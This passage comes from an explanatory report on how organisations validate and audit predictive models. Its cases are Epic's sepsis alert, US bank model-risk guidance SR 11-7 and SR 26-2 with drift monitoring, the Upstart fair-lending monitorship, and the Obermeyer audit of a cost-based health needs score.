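An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than chance. The middle row is close to the 2021 result, but it is not a fair test of prediction. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered something before the patient met the criteria, so many of the model's seemingly early predictions came after clinicians had begun to act.

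The model's reliance on clinicians' orders may not explain all of that lost accuracy. Less data is available early in a stay, which would make the task harder for any model. To test this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no access to orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That drop of 0.09 is more than half of the Epic model's 0.15, so the difficulty of early prediction may explain much of the fall. The Epic model still did slightly worse than the simple one when a warning would have been most useful.

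An order is also only a rough sign of suspicion, because doctors give fluids and antibiotics for many reasons and may not have suspected sepsis in some of these patients. Still, evidence from elsewhere supports the same conclusion. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the first version in two county emergency departments and found a median warning time of zero minutes.

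### When the alert changes the outcome

Accuracy becomes harder to measure once staff can see the alerts. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. Staff treat the flagged patients early, and 10 of the 30 never develop sepsis. The records then show 20 sepsis cases among the 100, so the model's precision seems to have fallen from 30% to 20%. A committee that trusted this figure might withdraw the model even though its alerts helped prevent sepsis.

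The error can also run in the opposite direction, making the model look more accurate than it is. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if someone orders a culture and gives antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both for a borderline patient, and the alert then counts as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that this could have inflated their results. They compared sepsis rates before and after launch and found no real change. That is partly reassuring, though prevented cases and extra diagnoses could cancel each other out.

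A silent evaluation before launch avoids both errors. Wong and colleagues wanted to run the old and new versions silently side by side, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care. A silent run can't show whether alerts help anyone, so the committee needs a comparison group to find that out.

A hospital can create a comparison group by introducing the alerts ward by ward, ideally in random order. Comparing wards that have the alerts with those still waiting for them helps to separate the model's effect from that of a bad flu season. Staff who move between wards can make the difference harder to detect.

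A hospital can also randomise the alerts. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes software at Stanford that can show a model's output for some patients and withhold it for others at random. The hospital can then measure the model's accuracy in the group without alerts, and the benefit of the alerts by comparing the two groups. This is only ethical if clinicians don't know whether the alerts help. Where clinicians won't accept randomisation, Corbin and colleagues suggest comparing patients just above and just below the cut-off. A patient who scores 6 is probably much like one who scores 5, so if the first gets antibiotics far sooner, the alert is the likely reason. This comparison gives little information about patients with very high scores.

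The emergency department at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomised trial of Epic's alerts before the second version came out. MetroHealth reported that patients whose clinicians saw the alerts got antibiotics sooner and had more days alive and out of hospital than patients given usual care. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as to doctors and nurses, which may have helped. But a study by Burgin and colleagues found that the model's trigger did not speed up antibiotic orders, according to The Hospitalist. A model with poor accuracy can apparently still be useful in a department with a good response plan, even if it is useless elsewhere.

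Simple before-and-after comparisons are weaker evidence. Cull and colleagues reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after their hospital introduced the alert. Dutta and colleagues caution that staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases. The death rate among diagnosed patients then falls even if no more patients survive.

The committee should also track alert volume and staff complaints, as well as accuracy. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. Kamran and colleagues cite evidence that the model ranked patients with and without Covid-19 about equally well. A monthly AUROC check might therefore not have revealed the problem, but a daily count of alerts or a nurse's complaint would have.

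### The second version

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Epic released it to customers in 2022. The company replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, switched from a regression formula to a large set of decision trees, and let each hospital retrain the model on its own past patients. The inputs still include medication staff have given, so the timing problem could in principle come back.

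Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 visits at four health systems. Dutta and colleagues ran it silently at Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, also ran it silently at Tufts Medicine's three hospitals, but without retraining it first. All the figures below use versions of the Sepsis-3 definition.

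| Health system | AUROC | Cut-off | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 60% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 60% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 60% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 60% | 20% |
| Mass General Brigham | 0.89 | 9 | 82% | 11% |
| Tufts Medicine | 0.86 | 25 | 62% | 14.5% |

The new version is clearly better than the old one, which had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients at the first four systems. When Wong and colleagues counted only the new version's scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC remained high, between 0.80 and 0.90.

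Local testing still matters because hospitals can need very different cut-offs. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 and Emory needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have missed far more than 40% of its cases. Epic's recommended cut-off for a first evaluation, 25, would have been too high for Michigan and too low for Emory.

Some of the AUROCs are also high in large part because many of the patients were easy to rank as low risk. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the visits ended with the emergency department sending the patient home, and almost none of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75 rather than 0.89.

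The evidence on timing is also mixed. Dutta and colleagues found no loss of accuracy under Sepsis-3 when they counted only predictions made before the first culture or antibiotic order, but the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they used the first lactate order as the cutoff. The Sepsis-3 onset may itself come late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reported that 153 clinicians who read descriptions of eight real cases would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before that onset. Clinicians may well act sooner on a written case than on a busy ward, but a warning a few hours before onset, such as the median of 3.4 hours at Mass General Brigham, is not necessarily early.

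Tuttle and colleagues also point out that most studies, including those in the table, measure whether the model flagged a patient at some point before sepsis, but a nurse who gets an alert wants to know whether the patient is likely to develop sepsis soon. When they tested how well each score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC at Tufts fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts per true one rose from 6 to 24. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop, to between 0.75 and 0.85 over a 12-hour window, perhaps because their hospitals had retrained the model.

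Hospitals often mute repeated alerts for some hours after the first, as Wong and colleagues recommend. In the Tufts data, though, muting for eight hours cut the AUROC to 0.53, because an early false alarm could silence a later, correct one. A hospital should therefore test the model with its muting rule switched on. The Tufts result comes from one health system and an untrained version of the model, so it doesn't show that muting is always a mistake.

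Subgroup results also depend on the measure used. Wong and colleagues compared AUROCs by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major gaps beyond what differences in sepsis rates would explain. At Tufts, the AUROC was higher for patients under 34 (0.87) than for those over 69 (0.75), but at the cut-off actually used, the model caught only 35% of sepsis cases in the younger group and 67% in the older one. The younger group had only 54 cases, so the 35% could be off by about 13 points, but the gap between the groups is too large to be due to chance. The higher sensitivity in older patients came with many false alarms, as about a third of those without sepsis triggered an alert.

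None of these three studies measured whether the new version saves lives.

### How many hospitals test

Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without validating them internally, citing a 2025 study by Nong and colleagues, *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals*. It is also somewhat concerning that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version of the model in August 2025, when 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second. Some of those still using the first version may have tested it and found it adequate, since it did better at some hospitals than at others.

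Any survey on this subject is limited because "we tested it locally" can describe very different tests. A hospital with Michigan's data could have counted every score up to discharge, measured an AUROC of 0.87, and truthfully answered yes. Likewise, a hospital that compared only AUROCs across age groups could say it had tested for bias without ever learning that the model missed most cases among young adults. It would be more useful to ask hospitals which scores they counted and what result would have stopped the launch.

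### A local validation protocol

A committee can settle six things before anyone looks at the results.

1. **Data.** Run the model silently on consecutive patients until there are several hundred sepsis cases, and report everyone for whom it gave no usable score. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases dropped out of the second version's evaluation because they met the criteria in the first hour without a blood count, which the model needs. A sensitivity of 60% among the remaining patients overstates what the ward will get.

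2. **Outcome.** Choose the definition of sepsis that matches the treatment decision, and repeat the analysis with a second one. Have clinicians check a sample of charts. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35.

3. **Time window.** Count only scores from before the first order that suggests suspicion of sepsis. Report the median warning time, and check individual alerts as well as whole stays.

4. **Threshold.** Set the cut-off from local data and the number of patients staff can assess. At Mass General Brigham, a cut-off of 9 would have flagged about 250 patients a day across nine hospitals, of whom about 29 would have had sepsis. That might be manageable if a nurse takes a quick look at each, but it would be reckless if every alert led to antibiotics.

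5. **Subgroups.** Compare sensitivity and false positive rates at the chosen cut-off by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and do the same for emergency, ward and intensive care patients.

6. **The result that blocks launch.** Write it down in advance. One sensible rule is that the model must beat a simple score based on vital signs before clinicians have acted. The first version would have failed this at Michigan, with 0.47 against 0.51. The committee also needs a minimum sensitivity for each large subgroup and a maximum number of assessments per true case. These limits are hard to borrow from elsewhere. The sepsis trial in *AEGIS* rejected any version with a sensitivity under 65%, but its authors call their thresholds illustrative. Kamran and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting a precision of 60%, while the second version never got above 50% at Mass General Brigham at any cut-off. A committee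 that adopted the 60% rule would have to turn the model down, and one that wants it only to prompt a quick check by a nurse could reasonably set the bar much lower.

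## US banks: independent validation and continuing monitoring of models

US government supervisors have asked banks to test their models since at least 2000, whereas hospitals mostly set up their AI oversight committees by choice. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and at what price, how much capital to hold against losses, and which payments look fraudulent. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued broad guidance on "model risk", the harm that can follow when a bank relies on a faulty model or misuses a good one. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve letter that came with it. On 17 April 2026, those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, which is shorter and less demanding.

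### Why the validators should not be the builders

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on risk models that underestimated how often investments would lose value together, and too few independent people challenged those models. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* gives this history as the reason for SR 11-7. Such underestimates can be large. Suppose two loans each have a 5% chance of default. If the defaults are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 0.25%. If both borrowers work at the same factory and would default only if it closed, the chance is 5%, or 20 times as high.

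Developers are badly placed to find such an error because they chose the assumption and want the bank to approve their model. The model's users may not be much better placed. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) says that users are less likely to challenge a result that gives them an advantage. If a model underestimates defaults, for example, the lending team can approve more loans and meet its targets, and the losses may not appear for a year or two. The supervisors therefore wanted each model to be validated by people who had neither built nor used it and had no stake in whether it passed.

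In their 2011 guidance on model risk, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency called the aim of independent review "effective challenge" and said that it depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators have better incentives when they are separate from developers and are paid for the quality of their reviews. Competence means knowing both the statistics and the line of business. Influence is probably the hardest to secure, since a validator can be independent and right and still lose an argument with the head of lending.

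The 2011 guidance said that risk-control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use. If validation found significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until they were fixed. If the flaws were too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model. Michigan Medicine's charter gives its committee no such power over live tools. The supervisors also suggested looking for cases in which validation had changed a model or its use. Such cases are better evidence that a committee is working than the approval counts that hospitals publish.

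Developers could still do some of the testing, as long as an independent party reviewed it critically and added its own tests. The supervisors said they would judge independence by actions and outcomes as well as by who reports to whom.

### One loan model under SR 26-2

Suppose a bank with $80 billion in assets buys a model that estimates how likely a personal-loan applicant is to default. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes what the bank would ideally do with the model.

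The bank first works out the model's materiality, or how much it matters to the business. This depends on exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio, and on what the model is used for. A model that helps the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks usually counts as riskier than one that does neither. A model used to decide on $4 billion of loans needs thorough validation. If the bank used the same model only for a $5 million pilot, it might just identify the model as immaterial and watch whether its exposure grows. Materiality is separate from inherent risk, which rises with complexity, doubtful assumptions and poor data.

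The bank then adds the model to its inventory, with enough detail for staff to understand the model's risks alone and in combination with other models. If the bank's mortgage, credit card and personal-loan models all use the same credit bureau's data, one error in that data could affect all three. A bank-wide inventory makes this shared risk easier to spot.

Validators next examine the model's conceptual soundness: whether its design, data and assumptions make sense for this use. If the vendor trained the model on people with long credit histories and the bank lends mainly to recent graduates, the vendor's good accuracy figures are weak evidence that it will work for the bank. When a machine-learning model is too complex to read like a formula, validators may learn more by comparing it with a simpler model.

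A vendor that sells a bank a model may not share its code or training data, but the bank is still responsible for validating the model. The 2011 guidance suggested using sensitivity analysis more in such cases. Staff might raise an applicant's income by 1%, for instance, and check that the predicted risk doesn't jump. The guidance also advised banks to have a plan in case the vendor stops supporting the model.

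Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what later happened. If the model predicts that 5% of 2,000 borrowers will default within a year, the bank should expect about 100 defaults. If the model is right and the defaults are unrelated, the number would usually fall between about 81 and 119, so 130 would need an explanation. But one factory closure could add 30 defaults, and validators would then have to decide whether the model is wrong or the bank has too many borrowers in one town.

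In ongoing monitoring, the bank repeats these checks as customers, products and the economy change. If performance worsens, the bank can adjust the model, rebuild it, or apply an "overlay", a correction to its output such as raising every predicted default rate by a fifth. Effective challenge should continue from development through monitoring.

Internal auditors check whether the validators were rigorous and independent of the lending team, and whether anyone fixed the problems they found. Under the 2011 guidance, auditors also tested whether the model inventory was complete, and any who had helped with validation had to stay out of the audit of the whole process. Auditors don't normally validate the loan model again. This division of labour makes sense, because a second validation would give the bank another opinion on one model but might not reveal that others had never been validated.

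### What the agencies relaxed

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | all, in proportion to their use of models | chiefly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Regular review | every model at least once a year | depends on the model |
| Severely flawed model | the bank should reject it | the bank considers adjusting or rebuilding it |
| Inventory | banks should keep one | "common industry practice" |
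| Cases where staff override the model | banks should track and analyse them | no mention |
| Board of directors | ultimately responsible | no mention |

The definition of a model is also narrower and now excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Duke Health's registry, by contrast, includes such simple tools.

The largest change is in enforcement. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act against a bank that breaks the law, or whose poor management of model risk amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. But an examiner who finds an unvalidated model cannot criticize the bank just for ignoring the guidance. SR 11-7 was also formally guidance, but American Banker notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress,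 concluded that it was in effect a rule.

Supporters see SR 26-2 as a way to match effort to risk. A large bank may have hundreds of models, and reviewing every minor one each year takes validators away from the models that could cause serious losses. The consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) describes the new approach as "materiality-based". Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, contrasts the old concern about bad models with a new recognition that not using models is also a risk.

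Critics reply that the agencies have weakened the duty itself, because validators can no longer warn that examiners will object, an argument executives take seriously. This criticism seems right about enforcement, but less so about the yearly review. Proportionality can justify lighter checks on minor models and small banks, but the agencies' promise not to criticize also covers the largest banks and their most important models.

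### Generative AI after SR 26-2

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text, code or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. The agencies called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and left each bank to choose suitable controls. A bank could therefore have detailed guidance for a 20-year-old credit-scoring model but none from SR 26-2 for an AI agent that handles loan applications.

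The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said that the agencies would soon ask the public for information about banks' use of AI. In July, CRA still described that request as planned. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that examiners had meanwhile begun to ask about AI during routine examinations.

The most substantial step so far is the OCC's (2026) framework for examiners on banks' use of what the agency calls "Super Intelligence", including agentic systems. It covers uses such as credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. It addresses human control, testing, performance monitoring, vendors and independent challenge, and includes an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers. The framework brings back much of SR 11-7's subject matter for the newest systems,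 this time as a guide to what examiners should evaluate.

*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the state supervisors' umbrella group also published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, including many below the $30 billion threshold.

### Detecting drift before the loans go bad

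A bank may have to wait two years to find out whether a borrower defaults. The 2011 guidance recommended early-warning measures for models with such long horizons. One that lenders often use is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the scores of current applicants with the scores the bank expected, usually from the data behind the model. Analysts divide the scores into bands and add up one term for each:

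PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

Suppose the bank expected 50% of applicants to be low risk, 30% medium and 20% high. This quarter the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%.

| Score band | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
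| High risk | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.063 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a fall in one band can't cancel out a rise in another. The same ten-point shift also counts for more in the high-risk band because it was smaller to begin with.

Analysts customarily start to investigate at a PSI of about 0.1, so 0.063 would not trigger a warning. Neither SR 11-7 nor SR 26-2 mentions the index or that threshold, and a bank has to decide whether the threshold suits its own business. In this example, the share of high-risk applicants has grown by half. If 2% of low-risk, 5% of medium-risk and 10% of high-risk borrowers default, and the bank lends to all of them, expected defaults rise from 4.5 to 5.3 per 100 loans. The model may still be working perfectly and correctly rating the applicants as riskier. The bank would still want to know about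 the change, since a competitor may have started turning high-risk applicants away.

The index doesn't detect changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. Suppose the shares stay at 50%, 30% and 20%, but a recession doubles the default rate in every band. The PSI is zero, although defaults rise from 4.5 to 9 per 100 loans. The model still ranks people correctly, so its AUROC might hardly change, but its calibration is badly wrong. Only outcomes analysis would show this directly, and it takes time. Counting borrowers who miss one of their first few payments gives an earlier but rougher signal.

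A single index for all applicants can also hide a large change in a small group. Suppose a tenth of applicants belong to a group whose scores move from 50/30/20 to 20/30/50 while everyone else's stay the same. The overall PSI is about 0.006, but the PSI for the group alone is about 0.55. A small lender would also get many false warnings, because with ten bands and only 100 new applicants, chance alone produces a PSI of about 0.09 on average.

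The bank therefore needs to monitor inputs, outcomes and its main customer groups as well. Tracking overrides is also useful, even though the agencies dropped it from the new text. If loan officers keep overruling the model and usually turn out to be right, the model probably needs revision.

### Upstart and the search for a fairer model

The agencies define materiality by a model's importance to the bank. A small loan programme may be immaterial to an $80 billion bank even if it wrongly turns away thousands of people. Fair-lending tests measure the effect on applicants. One of the most detailed public examples is the testing of Upstart, a US company whose machine-learning model evaluates applicants for its partner banks and investors.

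Upstart's model uses borrowers' education as well as their finances. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that otherwise similar applicants paid more if they had attended certain colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this. That December, Upstart, the centre and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed that the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax would test the model as an independent monitor, with help from statisticians and data scientists.

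Before testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by average admission-test scores to using their graduates' average income. Where at least 80% of a college's students belonged to one racial group, it compared the college with the average for such colleges. For example, graduates might earn an average of $40,000 at these colleges and $50,000 at others. A college in the first group whose graduates earned $44,000 would then count the same as one in the second whose graduates earned $55,000, because each is 10% above its group's average.

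The monitor first looked for proxies, meaning variables that predict default only or mainly because they reveal a protected characteristic such as race. It found no good evidence of any. Some variables could predict whether a borrower was 62 or older, but that did not seem to be why they predicted default. The monitor tested variables one at a time, but machine-learning models combine them, so it could not rule out that some combination acted as a proxy.

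It then tested for disparate impact, which can occur without any proxy or intent. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) sets out three steps:

1. Does the model put a protected group at a disadvantage?
2. Does the model serve a legitimate business need?
3. Could a less discriminatory model also meet that need?

In the first step, the monitor compared approvals using an impact ratio, here a group's approval rate divided by that of a comparison group. If a lender approved 50% of white applicants and 43% of Black applicants, the ratio would be 0.86. The monitor treated a ratio below 0.90 as a meaningful disparity if it was unlikely to be due to chance. This is stricter than the 0.80 threshold of the "four-fifths rule" used in employment. The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in each period tested. Women had lower approval rates than men,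 but their ratio did not fall below 0.90. The monitor had to estimate applicants' race, and it left out Native American and multiracial applicants because the estimates for them were too unreliable.

A gap of this kind requires a search for alternatives but does not prove a violation. Relman Colfax, the monitor, had often seen such gaps in other lenders' models. It assumed that predicting default and early repayment was a legitimate need, then used software to try many combinations of Upstart's variables and many training settings. It measured each resulting model's accuracy and approval gaps. An acceptable alternative could not create a large new gap for another group or make an existing one significantly worse.

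Upstart's data showed repayment only for people whom Upstart had approved and who had taken the loan, a gap that no search could fix. If an earlier model wrongly rejected reliable borrowers, nobody could see that they would have repaid, and every new model would learn from the same incomplete record.

The search found a model that would probably have been viable and would have reduced the gap for Black applicants. But Upstart had already updated its own model by then, so the monitor recommended repeating the search at each update. A committee will have the same problem if it takes many months to test a model and the model is updated more often than that.

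### The disagreement over equal accuracy

Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), says that Upstart adopted nearly all the recommendations. The company now tests for disparate impact before every update and searches for alternative models when a ratio falls below 0.90. Relman Colfax and Upstart could not agree on how accurate an alternative had to be.

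Suppose the current model scores 80 on a measure of accuracy, and its real performance will probably fall between 78 and 82. An alternative scores 79. The monitor would accept the alternative because 79 is within that range. Upstart would compare the two models directly. If it found that the alternative was worse by 1 point, give or take 0.3, it would reject it as less accurate. The difference can be more certain than either score because both models make many of the same mistakes on the same borrowers.

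Upstart's comparison is the better test of whether the alternative is less accurate, but it doesn't settle whether a one-point difference matters. Upstart argued that it does, because the lenders and investors who fund its loans are very sensitive to accuracy. Relman Colfax replied that developers tune the current model to score as well as possible on the chosen measure, so fairer models will usually score slightly lower. It said a lender that insists on equal accuracy would rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, and the search for one would risk becoming "window-dressing".

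Some lenders avoid the argument by deciding in advance how much accuracy they are willing to lose. If a bank does not rebuild a model until its accuracy has dropped by 5%, it may also accept a fairer model that is up to 5% less accurate. This seems the most reasonable approach, and it ties the fairness test to ordinary monitoring. A lender that ignores a 3% loss from drift will struggle to explain why it cannot accept the same loss to reduce a racial gap. The figure must still suit the business, and Upstart could argue for a smaller one than a traditional bank would.

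The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement. Upstart said its own method could also reduce gaps substantially, but the monitor did not verify this. The method uses a second model to detect disparities and adjust the first to reduce them. Upstart cited operational costs and planned to use the method for disparate impact only when a ratio fell below 0.80, but the monitor wanted a threshold of 0.90.

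Relman Colfax had the independence and skill that effective challenge requires, and unusually good access to data. It could publish its findings but could not make Upstart change the model. Publicity and the prior agreement may have helped get most of the recommendations adopted, but they were not enough to make Upstart adopt the one that might have cost its partners money.

### Disparate impact rules in late 2026

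The legal pressure to search for fairer models has since weakened. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule that removes disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule took effect on 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* says this is the first time in nearly 50 years that the agency responsible for the regulation has held that the Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

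According to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*, one of the bureau's reasons was that the Supreme Court has not recognised disparate-impact claims under every anti-discrimination law. It is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the changes, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the groups representing them. It was the second suit against the rule.

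Intentional discrimination remains illegal, so lenders still need to look for proxies. In 2015 the Supreme Court also accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, a separate law that covers home loans. But the OCC has withdrawn its 1997 guidance on credit scoring, which Relman Colfax had cited to support replacing a variable with one that is about as predictive but less discriminatory.

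Some states are moving in the opposite direction. Massachusetts settled with a student lender after alleging that it had not tested its AI models for disparate impact and had used colleges' default rates in ways that hurt some racial groups (National Law Review, *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI Based Fair Lending Violations*). In September, the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to block New Jersey's broad disparate-impact rule, arguing that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

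That objection has some merit, since a search like Upstart's uses estimates of race to choose between models. But the chosen model doesn't use race to score anyone, and a lender could defend choosing it by showing that it predicts default about as well as the old one. Until the courts decide, a lender that operates in several states has good reason to keep testing for disparate impact and to record why it accepted or rejected each alternative model.

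## A health-care needs score: how a bias audit finds the cause

A gap between groups may indicate a problem, but a committee needs to find the cause before it can decide what to change. One of the best-known audits to do this examined a score that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The problem was the target variable, the outcome a model learns to predict. Health systems used the score to judge how much care patients needed, but the developer had trained the model to predict how much their care would cost.

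### The score and the data

The extra care came from high-risk care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use a score to decide who gets one. By industry estimates, tools of this type are applied to about 200 million people in the US each year.

At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for the programme. For the rest of the top 45%, the hospital sent each patient's primary care doctor some background information and asked whether the programme would help.

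Outsiders rarely have access to a commercial model's training data and target variable, so they may be able to show a disparity but can only guess at its cause. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a large academic hospital that used the score. They had the model's inputs, its target, the scores, and records of what later happened to 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they finished the analysis.

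The hospital therefore already had most of what the audit needed. A later article from the same research group, *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it* (Brookings), points out that an auditor can check a model using only its scores and the outcomes, without seeing inside it. Yet nobody, including the developer, the health systems that bought the score, and regulators, had caught the bias.

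### How the audit found the cause

The score was supposed to measure need, so the researchers first compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. They counted each patient's active chronic conditions in the year that the score was meant to predict. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

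The researchers then checked whether the score predicted its own target, cost, equally well for both groups. It did.

| Patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Yearly cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Yearly cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

The score predicted Black patients' costs well. If it hadn't, the fault might have been in the training data, and more data might have fixed it. The researchers instead looked at the link between cost and need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. Among patients with the same specific conditions, the difference was still $1,144.

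All these patients had insurance, but the researchers list other barriers to care, such as transport, work, childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and surgery and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. The model correctly predicted that some sick people would receive less care, and the hospital took this to mean they needed less.

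Some standard checks would have missed the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed conventional validation as a reliable, well-measured target, and the model would have been approved. Selection rates would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off, so they qualified at about 1.6 times the white rate. They qualified more often because they were sicker, but still less often than their health warranted. An audit that reports only selection rates, like those under New York City's hiring law, would have found no disadvantage to Black patients.

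To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a score without the disparity. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the next patients to be swapped were equally healthy. The share of Black patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Predicting health instead of cost

The researchers next trained three models in the same way on the same data, changing only the target. None used race. The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for.

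| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Selecting patients by predicted chronic conditions instead of predicted total cost nearly doubled the share who were Black. The patients selected this way accounted for less of the total cost, but for almost as much of the avoidable cost, which comes from emergency visits and hospital stays that such a programme can hope to prevent. Even a hospital that cared only about saving money therefore had little reason to prefer the total-cost model.

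The 26.7% is far below the simulated 46.5%, probably for two reasons. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, information no model has in advance. It also never brought in a sick white patient from below the cut-off. The 46.5% is therefore better read as a measure of the size of the disparity than as a target for a repaired score.

When the researchers approached the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, the Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

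That is a large improvement, but the test used past data and a measure of success close to the new score's own target, so it couldn't show whether sicker patients would get better care. The manufacturer cooperated voluntarily and was still working with the researchers on a version for general use when the study came out.

Deleting race from the inputs would have changed nothing, because the model had never used it. If a white patient with four chronic conditions and a Black patient with five each cost $10,000 last year, a model that predicts future bills from past ones will predict similar bills for both, and the sicker patient gets no priority. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for organisations, adds that race can be a useful input if the target is right, because it may help the model predict need more accurately.

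Doctors' judgement corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and if it had picked those with the worst predicted health, 26.9%. The Coalition for Health AI's rating scheme counts expert review as a reason to rate a tool lower risk, but here the experts worked from a ranking that was already biased, and their review did not make up for it.

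### A procedure for other scores

A committee can repeat the audit on any score that helps decide who gets something scarce. Obermeyer and colleagues' playbook starts with the inventory and then essentially recommends four things.

1. Name the ideal target. Ask what decision the score informs and what the person making it most needs to know. For care management, that is who needs extra help and could benefit from it.

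2. Name the variable the model actually predicts. Staff may not know. In the playbook's example, the team's leader calls the tool a "risk engine", and only the developer's promotional material reveals that "risk" means next year's medical costs.

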